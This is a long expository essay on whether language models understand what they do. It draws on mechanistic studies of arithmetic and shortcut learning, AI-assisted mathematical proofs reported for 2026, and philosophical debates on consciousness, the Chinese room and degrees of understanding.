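An error may also occur because other parts of the model outweigh the procedure. Kim and colleagues, and later Valentino and colleagues, found a circuit in language models that correctly judges syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises like the one about trout, by their form alone. Queloz and Beckmann give an example: all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. This is valid as long as there are apples. But other mechanisms respond to how believable the statements are, which makes the model less likely to accept the argument. Anyone who saw only the answer might think the model had no grasp of logical form.

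Interventions can reveal when unreliable mechanisms in a model interfere with reliable ones. Rai and colleagues studied models that failed to balance parentheses because the unreliable mechanisms had more influence. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. The models already had the mechanisms they needed, but without the intervention they would still have given users wrong answers. Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound procedure controls its output.

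Finally, a model may not have enough computation to finish a problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can process its internal state repeatedly before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". With the same weights, it preferred "jars" after a few rounds of processing and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. Similarly, on the scrambled-alphabet problems with neighboring letters, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% at low reasoning effort and 99.2% at high effort.

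### Success by shortcut

Correct answers can be just as misleading. In a 2025 study described by Queloz and Beckmann, Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did this reliably, but partly by using actors' names, some of which had appeared mostly in positive reviews and others mostly in negative ones. The name affected the classification before the model had fully processed the review. When the researchers replaced it with a name that had the opposite association, the classification often changed. Testing the model on more reviews with the same pattern would not have revealed that it was relying on names.

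Lewis and Mitchell noticed a possible shortcut in a set of 18 problems that ask which of two stories is analogous to a third. The correct story often matches the third sentence by sentence, so a model could choose it without comparing causes and effects. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 got 16 problems right when the correct story came first and 11 when it came second.

Familiar test questions create a similar risk. Shojaee and colleagues report that people did better on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse. They suggest that the models may have seen some of the older problems in training.

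### Which failures still count

A good test uses new problems and checks that they have solutions. It also includes a simple question to confirm that the model has taken in any changed rule, as Wu and colleagues did with base 9. People should take the test with the same instructions and practice as the model. Hodel and West used people's scores only to confirm that their problems were reasonable, which avoids treating human performance as the definition of success. If a model fails, researchers can change one condition at a time, by giving it more room to reason, a few worked examples or a tool for counting.

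The kind of mistake also matters. A model that answers 101 to the base-9 sum may have slipped while carrying, but one that answers 89 has probably added in base 10. If it keeps answering 89 after passing the check, seeing worked examples and having enough room to reason, that is good evidence that it doesn't understand addition in base 9. The evidence is stronger if researchers examine the model's internal workings and find no procedure for carrying at nine, although they could miss one because a model may have several ways of doing the same task.

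A failure is also strong evidence against understanding when an irrelevant detail changes the answer. If a model reverses its verdict on a film because of an actor's name, it did not reach that verdict by understanding the review, even if it could have understood the review in other circumstances. But a failure on one subject is weak evidence about other subjects or other models. GLM-5.3's low score on these letter analogies is a reason to doubt its grasp of them, but not to doubt GPT-5.4's.

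## Do models understand mathematics or only handle its notation?

A model can use a shortcut to classify a film review correctly, but a shortcut is much less likely to produce a long mathematical proof, because each step has to follow from earlier ones. In 2026, language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But producing a correct proof does not establish understanding, since a person can check a proof line by line without understanding it.

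### Checking a proof

Gupta and Pruthi quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that some people say they understand a proof once they have checked that each step is correct. Most, he thought, also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". Gupta and Pruthi add, from a list by the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, that someone who understands a proof can pick out the key step from the routine ones, explain why the steps are natural to try, and outline the overall strategy.

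A proof that Don Zagier published in 1990 is easy to check and hard to understand. It is one sentence long, and it shows that every prime number p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For example, 13 = 9 + 4. Zagier considers all triples of positive whole numbers (x, y, z) for which x² + 4yz = p. If a triple has y = z, then p = x² + (2y)², which is a sum of two squares, so he only has to show that such a triple exists. He uses this rule, which turns each triple into a triple of the same kind:

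- if x < y − z, the new triple is (x + 2z, z, y − x − z)
- if y − z < x < 2y, it is (2y − x, y, x − y + z)
- if x > 2y, it is (x − 2y, x − y + z, y)

Applying the rule twice gives back the original triple, so the rule pairs up all the triples except any it leaves unchanged. It always leaves exactly one unchanged, so the number of triples is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs up the triples, except any with y = z. Since the number of triples is odd, at least one must have y = z. For 13, the triples are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier's rule pairs the last two. Swapping y and z pairs the first two and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

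Anyone who knows school algebra can check this, but the rule seems unmotivated. Mathematicians later found a picture that explains it. The picture shows a square with sides of length x and a y-by-z rectangle attached to each side, like the sails of a windmill. You can usually divide the outline into a square and four rectangles in two ways, and Zagier's rule switches between them. The picture doesn't make the proof more certain, but it lets people explain why the rule was worth trying.

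A program that only checks the steps of a proof is like someone who follows every domino in Hofstadter's machine without noticing that 641 is prime. A language model can do more than check steps, but a good explanation of Zagier's proof would be weak evidence of understanding, because the model could draw on the many explanations people have written.

Formalists hold that mathematics consists of deriving strings of symbols from other strings by fixed rules. They can reply that a model that uses the rules correctly has grasped all there is to grasp, because the notation doesn't stand for anything further. This is more plausible for numbers than for physical objects, since numbers can't be seen or touched. But the rules allow endless correct steps that prove nothing useful, just as the rules of chess allow terrible moves, and we wouldn't say that someone who knows only how the pieces move understands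 chess well. A formalist could count choosing good steps as part of using the rules correctly, but we would then need to know how a model chooses them.

### Adding with circles

Researchers know most about how models do simple arithmetic. One method works like adding hours on a clock. Eight o'clock is 240 degrees around the dial from twelve, and adding six hours turns the hand another 180 degrees. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

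In 2023, in a different study from their work on Othello, Neel Nanda and other colleagues found a small transformer that adds in this way. They had trained it on a clock with 113 positions, on which 100 + 20 is 7. The network turned each number into an angle and stored the angle's sine and cosine. It then combined them using identities from trigonometry such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

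With 113 positions on one circle, neighboring numbers are only about three degrees apart and easy to confuse. The network therefore used several circles, each with a different distance between consecutive numbers. Numbers that almost coincide on one circle are far apart on another, and only the right answer fits all the circles. The network had trained on less than a third of the possible sums but got nearly all the others right, so it had learned a general method.

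Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it uses ordinary addition rather than this circle to work out which month is eight months after June. It adds 8 and 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February.

In one experiment, researchers moved the part of a model's internal state that holds the result from one question to another. When they moved it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from a question about months into a sum, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, sometimes with an extra hundred, and never gave a month. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September, so at that stage it was working with a number and had not yet chosen a month.

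Just 28 units in one layer do most of the adding. Groups of them work on circles that start again after 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For a sum of 14, some of the positions are:

| Numbers on the circle | Position of 14 | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 4 | 288° |
| 10 | 4 | 144° |
| 20 | 14 | 252° |

When Feucht and colleagues switched off the 28 units, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept these units and switched off all the others of their type in that layer, accuracy fell only to 86%.

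The model uses these units for months, days of the week, hours and plain sums. "June" and "6" are different notation, but the model treats them as the same quantity when it adds. This is good evidence that the model handles more than notation, at least for addition.

The model's grasp of the calendar is less secure. It correctly answered 82% of the questions about months when the interval was no more than a year, and most of its mistakes came when the count passed December. Even when it gave the wrong month, the experiments often showed that it had computed the right sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October. It also failed when Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for remainders after division by 12, much as GPT-4 had trouble with sums in base 9. Someone who understands why 14 leads to February should see that finding the month and finding the remainder are the same task. Feucht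 and colleagues studied only one model and did not test questions that count backward.

### A bag of heuristics

Other experiments on similar models suggest a less orderly method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including Llama3-8B. They found units that follow narrow rules. When the model calculates 226 − 68, for example, one unit raises the probability of answers between 150 and 180, and another responds because 226 is even. Each unit makes the correct answer, 158, slightly more likely. They matched 91% of the most important units to simple rules of this kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

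They tested this by switching off all the units that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. They also found that more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together these rules gave the correct answer slightly less support, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules.

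Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same units. A unit that favors even answers looks like a narrow heuristic on its own, but one would also expect to find it in a method that uses a circle with two positions. Arora and colleagues found units in Llama 3.1 8B that track a sum's last digit and whether it is odd or even, and noted that Nikankin's group had already found similar units. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of units for each digit of the answer.

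Rough rules can also combine into an exact method. If an estimate is off by less than 5, knowing the last digit of the sum is enough to correct it, which is roughly how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. So finding heuristics in a model doesn't show that it fails to understand addition. It matters more whether the rules combine to give the right answer for every sum or only for common ones.

The evidence that the rules connect across operations is weaker. In Nikankin's experiments, about 45% of the units important for each operation were important for that operation alone. Someone who understands arithmetic knows that subtraction undoes addition and that multiplication repeats it. A model could represent these connections even if it uses different units for each operation, but neither study shows that it does.

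### The proofs of 2026

Models that prove theorems are much more capable than Llama and can write out long chains of reasoning, so how a small model adds two numbers tells us little about how they work. But their results are easier to check than almost anything else a model writes, because many are in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer can verify every step.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is about lists of requirements in which each requirement links two unknown values, so that either value determines the other. If all the requirements can hold together, a solution is easy to find because you can choose one value and work out the rest. The conjecture says that it is extremely hard to tell lists where almost all the requirements can hold together from lists where almost none can. It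 implies that for many practical problems, computers cannot efficiently find approximate solutions even slightly better than those from a standard method, unless they can also efficiently solve a huge class of other hard problems. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently almost no human had yet understood any of the new proofs.

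The same release included a faster way to multiply matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For two grids with n rows and n columns, the number of steps in earlier methods grows roughly as n to the power 2.373, and the new method lowers the power to 2.25. Aaronson notes that the new method takes a completely different approach. Only some of the 372 results came with Lean certificates.

On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. The ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as the claim that prime numbers are spread out almost as evenly as if each number x had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. For numbers up to a million, those chances add up to about 78,630,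 and there are actually 78,498 primes. The hypothesis limits the growth of this difference to roughly the square root of the largest number considered, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and that several independent programs accept the proof. One of those programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

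This case clearly illustrates Poincaré's distinction between checking a proof and understanding it. A program checked the whole proof in less time than a person would need to read a short chapter, but nobody would say that the program understands prime numbers. Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would run to about 60,000 pages. That length is poor evidence about Claude's understanding, since Alpöge said he had made the proof long partly as a joke and most of it was probably unnecessary.

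### What a new proof shows

A model can get a small sum right because it has seen the sum before, or because a few rough rules happen to agree on the answer. Neither explains how a model could prove a theorem that nobody had proved before. The model may have learned most of the techniques from mathematicians' papers, but it still had to choose and combine them, and one false step could have invalidated the proof.

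Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, thinks that this proof does more than combine familiar techniques. In messages to Aaronson, her husband, she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". Such a code writes information with so much repetition that someone can detect errors by reading just a few places. A noise test compares a place in the code with a slightly altered one. Moshkovitz said the construction was neither of two well-known codes, and called it "alien craziness". If she is right, the system did more than apply methods it had read about.

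A new construction could still come from trial and error. Evolution produced eyes without understanding optics, and a system could generate huge numbers of ideas and keep whatever a checker accepts. But blind search would almost never find a long proof. With only ten possible choices at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, far more than any computer could examine. The system must have had some way of favouring useful steps, and in people we would regard that ability as a large part of mathematical understanding. OpenAI's results covered many areas, which makes it less likely that the ability depends on tricks specific to one problem.

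A person may also deserve part of the credit. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he started with an easier version of the setting and steered Claude towards one that might let them combine two ideas, and that Claude later made a crucial suggestion. The proof is therefore evidence about what a mathematician and a model can do together.

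Moshkovitz's first impressions also give some idea of how a model does on Avigad's list. The paper on the Unique Games Conjecture did badly. She found it almost impossible to read without AI help, partly because it relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results. Readers need such an explanation to see why a step is natural. But when she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the noise test was supposed to guarantee, it combined statements from all over the paper into reasonable claims. Picking out and organizing the important claims is part of what Avigad requires.

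An author can understand a proof and still explain it badly. Training that rewards correct proofs may also do little to teach a model to explain them. A better test of understanding would be to ask the model which assumptions in a new proof could be weakened, which step would then fail first, and whether the same idea solves a related problem. Mathematicians could check the answers, and because the proof is new, the model would have no published explanations to repeat.

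### Whose understanding?

In September 2026, before any of these results appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that models can solve major problems but write that solving problems "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

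The medallists mean the understanding of human mathematicians. The declaration describes how a solution used to lead to years of talks, discussions and simplifications, and ideally to a textbook that students could follow. The medallists fear that if proofs arrive faster than people can do this work, the ideas in them will never become part of mathematics as a living subject. None of this implies that models don't understand what they prove, and the declaration takes no position on that.

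Their point about proxies does, however, bear on models. When only people could solve famous problems, a solution was a reliable sign of insight, because people couldn't find a long proof without it. We don't yet know whether a solution is also a reliable sign of insight in models.

People can also gain insight from a problem without solving it. Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, recalls in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down the differences between consecutive cubes (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and noticed that they rise by 6 each time. He then found a general rule for other powers. He made no progress on the theorem but learned a lot from the attempt, and a test that scored only finished proofs would not have measured what he learned.

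Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they don't fully understand. For example, the classification of finite simple groups, a central result of algebra, is thousands of pages long, and no individual can fully absorb it. Nguyen sees proofs by AI as a further step in the same direction. But various people have understood each part of the classification and can explain it to others, whereas the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no such group of readers when Alpöge released it.

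In the other reply, the mathematician M. Levent Doğan agrees that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why, but questions the assumption that AI will get better only at proving theorems. Models could also help explain them, as Astra did for Moshkovitz. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain and reconstruct its ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. If a model's explanations let them do this much sooner and prove related theorems without its help, it would be hard to maintain that the model had only been handling notation.

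## Does understanding require consciousness?

A reader can check every line of Zagier's proof and still be puzzled, then look at the windmill picture and suddenly see why it works. Many people have the feeling of that moment in mind when they talk about understanding. Philosophers call the capacity for feelings and other experiences phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as tasting coffee. If understanding requires phenomenal consciousness, we can't establish that a language model understands from its test scores or circuits unless they also establish that it has experiences.

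People who link understanding with consciousness may be making any of three claims:

- Understanding always involves an experience, so someone who is having no experience understands nothing at that moment.
- Understanding requires a conscious subject, someone who can have experiences even if she is not having one now.
- People usually have an experience when they understand something, but their understanding does not depend on it.

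### Two listeners, one broadcast

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the same news broadcast in French. Their experiences are very different because only Jacques understands the words. Strawson concludes that there is an experience of understanding in addition to the experience of hearing sounds.

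A critic could say that the two men's experiences differ only in how the French sounds, since Jacques notices where each word ends while Jack hears an unbroken stream. Jacques can also tell a friend what happened in the news, and Jack can't. So even if Strawson is right about the experience, the example doesn't show whether Jacques's understanding consists in the experience, the ability or both.

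Bourget (2015) argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* that grasping a thought is a conscious act. One of his examples is Jane, who has smoked for over fifteen years and knows the dangers well. When a colleague who also smokes gets lung cancer, she quits for good. She has learned nothing new about her own risk, but Bourget thinks she now grasps what she only believed before. He considers an inferential theory, on which grasping a thought means being able to use it properly in reasoning and decisions, but prefers a phenomenal theory, on which it means having the thought's content in conscious experience. In *Why Mary Left Her Room*, McSweeney endorses his arguments and proposes that we grasp something by matching what we think about with what we experience.

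Jane's case fits both theories, because the main sign of her new grasp is that she acts differently. The philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary is a better case for the phenomenal theory. Mary knows every physical fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can already work out what follows from a tomato's being red, yet she seems to understand redness better once she sees a red tomato. A defender of the inferential theory can reply that she has gained new abilities, such as recognizing red at a glance. Still, her case gives us some reason to doubt that a system without experiences could fully understand color or pain, though much less reason to doubt that it could understand prime numbers, which don't look or feel like anything.

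Bourget also applies his account to large numbers. He knows that the sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometers and can calculate with that number, but he doesn't think he really grasps it. As far as his conscious thoughts are concerned, the same numeral could stand for a number ten times as large. He concludes that with large numbers we mostly grasp the symbols and the rules for using them. If so, astronomers do much of their work without grasping the numbers. Most people would still say that an astronomer understands how big the sun is, which suggests that understanding requires less than grasping in Bourget's sense.

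### Understanding without experience

A woman who speaks French understands the language even in dreamless sleep, since it would be strange to say that she loses her French every night and regains it every morning. This kind of understanding is a lasting state, so it does not always involve an experience.

Bourget accepts that Mary, after seeing red, grasps redness "even when sound asleep". He explains that she is disposed to grasp it consciously if she needs to. On this account, a system that could never have experiences would lack this disposition and so would have no understanding. The sleeping Mary is consistent with the claim that understanding requires a conscious subject, because she can still have conscious experiences.

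Unconscious thinking is a better test of that claim. Block holds that thought, reasoning, memory and decision can all occur unconsciously, in an essay for *The Future of the Brain* (2014). The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache add in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the brain can parse sentences without awareness. In a 1998 experiment, they and their colleagues flashed a number too briefly for people to see it consciously, then showed a second number and asked whether it was larger than 5. People answered faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, so their brains had apparently processed the size of the unseen number.

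Whole solutions may also come from unconscious work. Poincaré reported that the answer to a mathematical problem came to him as he stepped onto a bus, when he wasn't thinking about it. But he had worked hard on the subject beforehand, and he checked the result afterward. Comparing a number with 5 is also a very small part of understanding numbers, and all these cases involve conscious people. They show that some of the work of understanding can happen without experience, but not that a system without any experiences could do all of it.

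The feeling of understanding is also unreliable. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write explanations. People can also understand something without feeling that they do. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam (2025) warns that consciousness might still seem mysterious even after scientists have developed a theory of it. When the feeling of understanding doesn't match the ability to explain, we usually trust the ability, so we say that someone who can't explain a zipper only thought she understood it.

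### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that computers cannot understand depends on one man's report about himself. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines that he knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. Rules in English tell him which symbols to send out in response to those that come in, based only on their shapes. Without his knowing it, the incoming symbols tell stories and ask questions about them. In one story, a man receives a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and Searle is asked whether the man ate it. Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands nothing. He concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

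Searle introduces the Chinese room as a way to test theories of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked as they describe. He has no experience of understanding the Chinese story he is given, but he also can't say in English what it is about, and he would stay where he was if a note in Chinese warned him that the room was on fire. Either the missing experience or the missing abilities could explain why we agree that he doesn't understand, so the thought experiment doesn't show that understanding requires experience. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright points out that the 1980 paper never mentions consciousness, although Searle later described it as an argument about consciousness too.

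According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle infers that the system wouldn't either, because it is now part of him. But a part of a person can do things that the person can't. A man who can't digest the sugar in milk may have gut bacteria that can. Similarly, a memorized program might understand Chinese without the man knowing, because he knows the program only as rules about shapes.

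This weakens Searle's answer but doesn't show that the system understands. He complains that his critics' only reason to think it does is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. Many functionalists, who define mental states by what those states do, would agree that answers alone are not enough. Millière and Buckner describe Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a database of all possible exchanges. A functionalist can say that this machine doesn't understand because its internal process is the wrong kind, and still hold that a system with the right kind would understand, regardless of what the man in the room felt.

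Wright thinks language models have the right kind of process, or at least important parts of it, and declares Searle's argument "dead". Searle wrote that programs have syntax but no semantics, meaning that they follow rules about symbols without grasping what the symbols mean. Wright replies that models do have semantics, because their internal states place words with similar meanings close together, and models that process images can also connect words with things.

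Searle meant his argument to cover every possible program, however, and in principle the man could run a language model by hand. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions for each token, so at one per second he would take about 500 years to produce one token, and he would know no more Chinese at the end. Searle also considered adding a camera, and replied that its pictures would reach the man as more meaningless symbols. Language models therefore don't refute the thought experiment, but they make its conclusion less convincing. The original room seemed to contain only rules for exchanging shapes, whereas a language model's calculations can include states that represent a disease or a place. The man couldn't tell us whether such states amount to understanding, because he wouldn't know they were there.

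### A workspace inside Claude

Researchers have found internal states in a language model that work somewhat like conscious thoughts in people. In 1995, Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely in reasoning, report it and act on it. According to global workspace theory, many specialized systems in the brain work unconsciously, and information becomes access-conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to them.

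Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity made the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They averaged the results across a thousand texts to find patterns that the model could generally put into words, not just those that affected one particular text. They call these patterns the J-space and found that it accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

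Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes several tests of what the J-space does. In one, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and Claude answered 6 instead of 8 when they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". In another, they replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern in questions about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match.

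They also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it continued in fluent Spanish. When they removed the most active patterns from the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it could hardly do any multi-step reasoning.

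These results bear on access consciousness because they distinguish information that Claude can report and reason with from information it uses only automatically. They don't show that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues find strong evidence that Claude has a special set of accessible representations, but they are not yet convinced that these form a single stream. Global workspace theory also says that the workspace connects separate specialized systems, and nobody has shown that Claude has these.

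Whether access is evidence of experience depends on one's theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. They expect the further question of what experience is like to disappear once scientists can explain the processing in enough detail. Even so, they urge caution about comparing Claude with people, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. Butlin and colleagues point out that scientists developed the theory to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people, so it may leave out conditions for consciousness that all people meet, such as having living cells. They now think it somewhat more likely that language models have experiences, but remain "highly uncertain".

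A model's reports of its own experience don't settle the question either. When the researchers disabled the J-space, Claude's language became flat and mechanical both when it described what it was like to be itself and when it described another person's experience in an imagined scene. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general. Searle could rely on his own report that he understood no Chinese, but a model has learned from human writing how people report their experiences and could produce such reports without experiencing anything.

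### What follows for models

If understanding requires consciousness, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is conscious should put the chance that it understands at 10% or less, however well it explains a proof. Evidence about its abilities would matter only if it also made consciousness more likely. But if consciousness merely accompanies understanding in people, we can judge whether a model understands without first deciding whether it is conscious.

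Masley takes the second view. He argues that human thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on access, which current models can have. On this view, the experiment with the Spanish passage is evidence about understanding, because it shows which information Claude can use for new purposes. Douglas Hofstadter, whom Dehaene and Naccache quote, thinks that when words behave enough like the things they stand for, there is thinking behind them. He also thinks that wherever there is thinking, there is consciousness. If he is right, evidence that a model thinks is also evidence that it is conscious.

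Even if a model were conscious, it might not understand what it writes. The man in Searle's room, for example, is conscious but doesn't understand Chinese. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines someone who carefully copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copyist is conscious and draws the signs on purpose. In Krzanowski's view, to understand them he would also need beliefs about what they represent, which could be true or false for him. A conscious language model might likewise experience something as it processed the word "hamburger" without knowing what a hamburger is.

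## Does understanding come in degrees and kinds, and is the dispute only about the word?

A cook, a food chemist and a child ordering a hamburger all know what a hamburger is, but some understand it better than others. The cook can say what will go wrong if the pan is too cold, and the chemist can explain why hot meat turns brown. Understanding also varies in breadth, since the chemist may know nothing about running a kitchen, and in reliability, since a good cook may forget things at the end of a double shift. Queloz and Beckmann describe someone who remembers only fragments of Kepler's laws from school. When she has to explain the laws to her children, she works on paper, revising her account until it is coherent. Few people would insist that she either understood orbits or didn't before she started writing.

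### Degrees of understanding

Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses the history of astronomy to show how understanding can deepen. Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars by filling in the gaps between his accurate records of where it had been. Kepler understood more with his ellipses, and Newton still more with his law of gravitation. Carl Friedrich Gauss could also explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance. A force that spreads out evenly from a point covers a sphere with an area of 4πr², so at twice the distance it covers four times the area and is a quarter as strong.

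On Freeborn's account, a system understands some property of a target, such as the position of Mars, if it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of the target.
2. This internal model tracks the property without memorizing it.
3. Stable rules connect the terms of the internal model with things in the target.
4. The system can use the internal model to work out the property, at least approximately.

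To distinguish tracking from memorizing, Freeborn looks at compression. A hypothesis H compresses a set of data D if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever someone must add to the hypothesis to recover the data. Suppose a list of 1,000 positions of Mars takes 20,000 bits. An ellipse might take 200 bits, plus 3 bits per position to correct small errors, for a total of 3,200. With 2,000 positions, the list grows to 40,000 bits, but the ellipse itself still takes only 200. Compression alone is not enough, because a system may compress a pattern that holds only in its training data, such as a link between actors' names and good reviews.

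Freeborn thinks that neural networks often meet his conditions for understanding, but that their understanding is "fractured". Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject, and they rely on many rules that work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere. He cites an extreme case in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to repeat whatever number it received, using only even numbers. The network could repeat nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. Freeborn's account covers neural networks in general, and he says that for language models we would have to ask separately whether a model understands language and whether this gives it an understanding of the world.

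### Kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding by what researchers find inside a model. A model has conceptual understanding of something if it has a single feature for that thing's many forms. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had a feature that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature to ten times its maximum activity and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

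A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does with its board. A model with principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure. One network seemed only to have memorized its examples, but after a researcher left it training over a vacation, it could solve new ones. Such networks usually become simpler inside when this happens.

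A model can reach different levels of understanding on different subjects, and it may use both a crude shortcut and a general procedure to answer the same question. Conceptual understanding in this sense requires little, because someone who can only recognize a particular bridge from pictures and descriptions understands very little about it.

Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that models differ from people in kind and not just in degree. People tend to understand through simple causal models, which they build from little data. Language models use statistical correlations on a scale that no person could handle. Mitchell and Krakauer describe such systems as "new species in a larger zoo of related concepts" and expect each species to suit different problems. They were writing in 2022, and experiments have since found internal concepts and general procedures in language models, which makes the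 contrast less sharp. They would also need to say what makes something a form of understanding, because if accurate prediction were enough, a long enough list of Brahe's astronomical observations would count.

Cappelen and Dever, who think that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions, speculate that models may also have "alien" contents, which people have no concepts for. For instance, an internal state might group situations in a way that no human word captures. It would be hard to show that such a state had any content. Researchers were able to identify Claude's preeclampsia features because they already had the concept and knew which symptoms to expect. If a state had alien content, they could still find that removing it made certain answers worse, but they might not be able to say what those answers had in common.

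### Many mechanisms, one answer

In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann proposed a more general account, which starts from their comparison of a model to a jury with nobody in charge. A new panel of jurors arrives each day, reads the notes on a shared table, adds its own and leaves. The panels correspond to the model's layers and the table to its shared internal state.

Models can also reach the same answer in more than one way. GPT-2 can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers switch off one of the parts that copy the name, later parts compensate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task by itself, penalizing the reuse of connections. It found several circuits with little overlap. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model's understanding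 of a subject need not be in one place.

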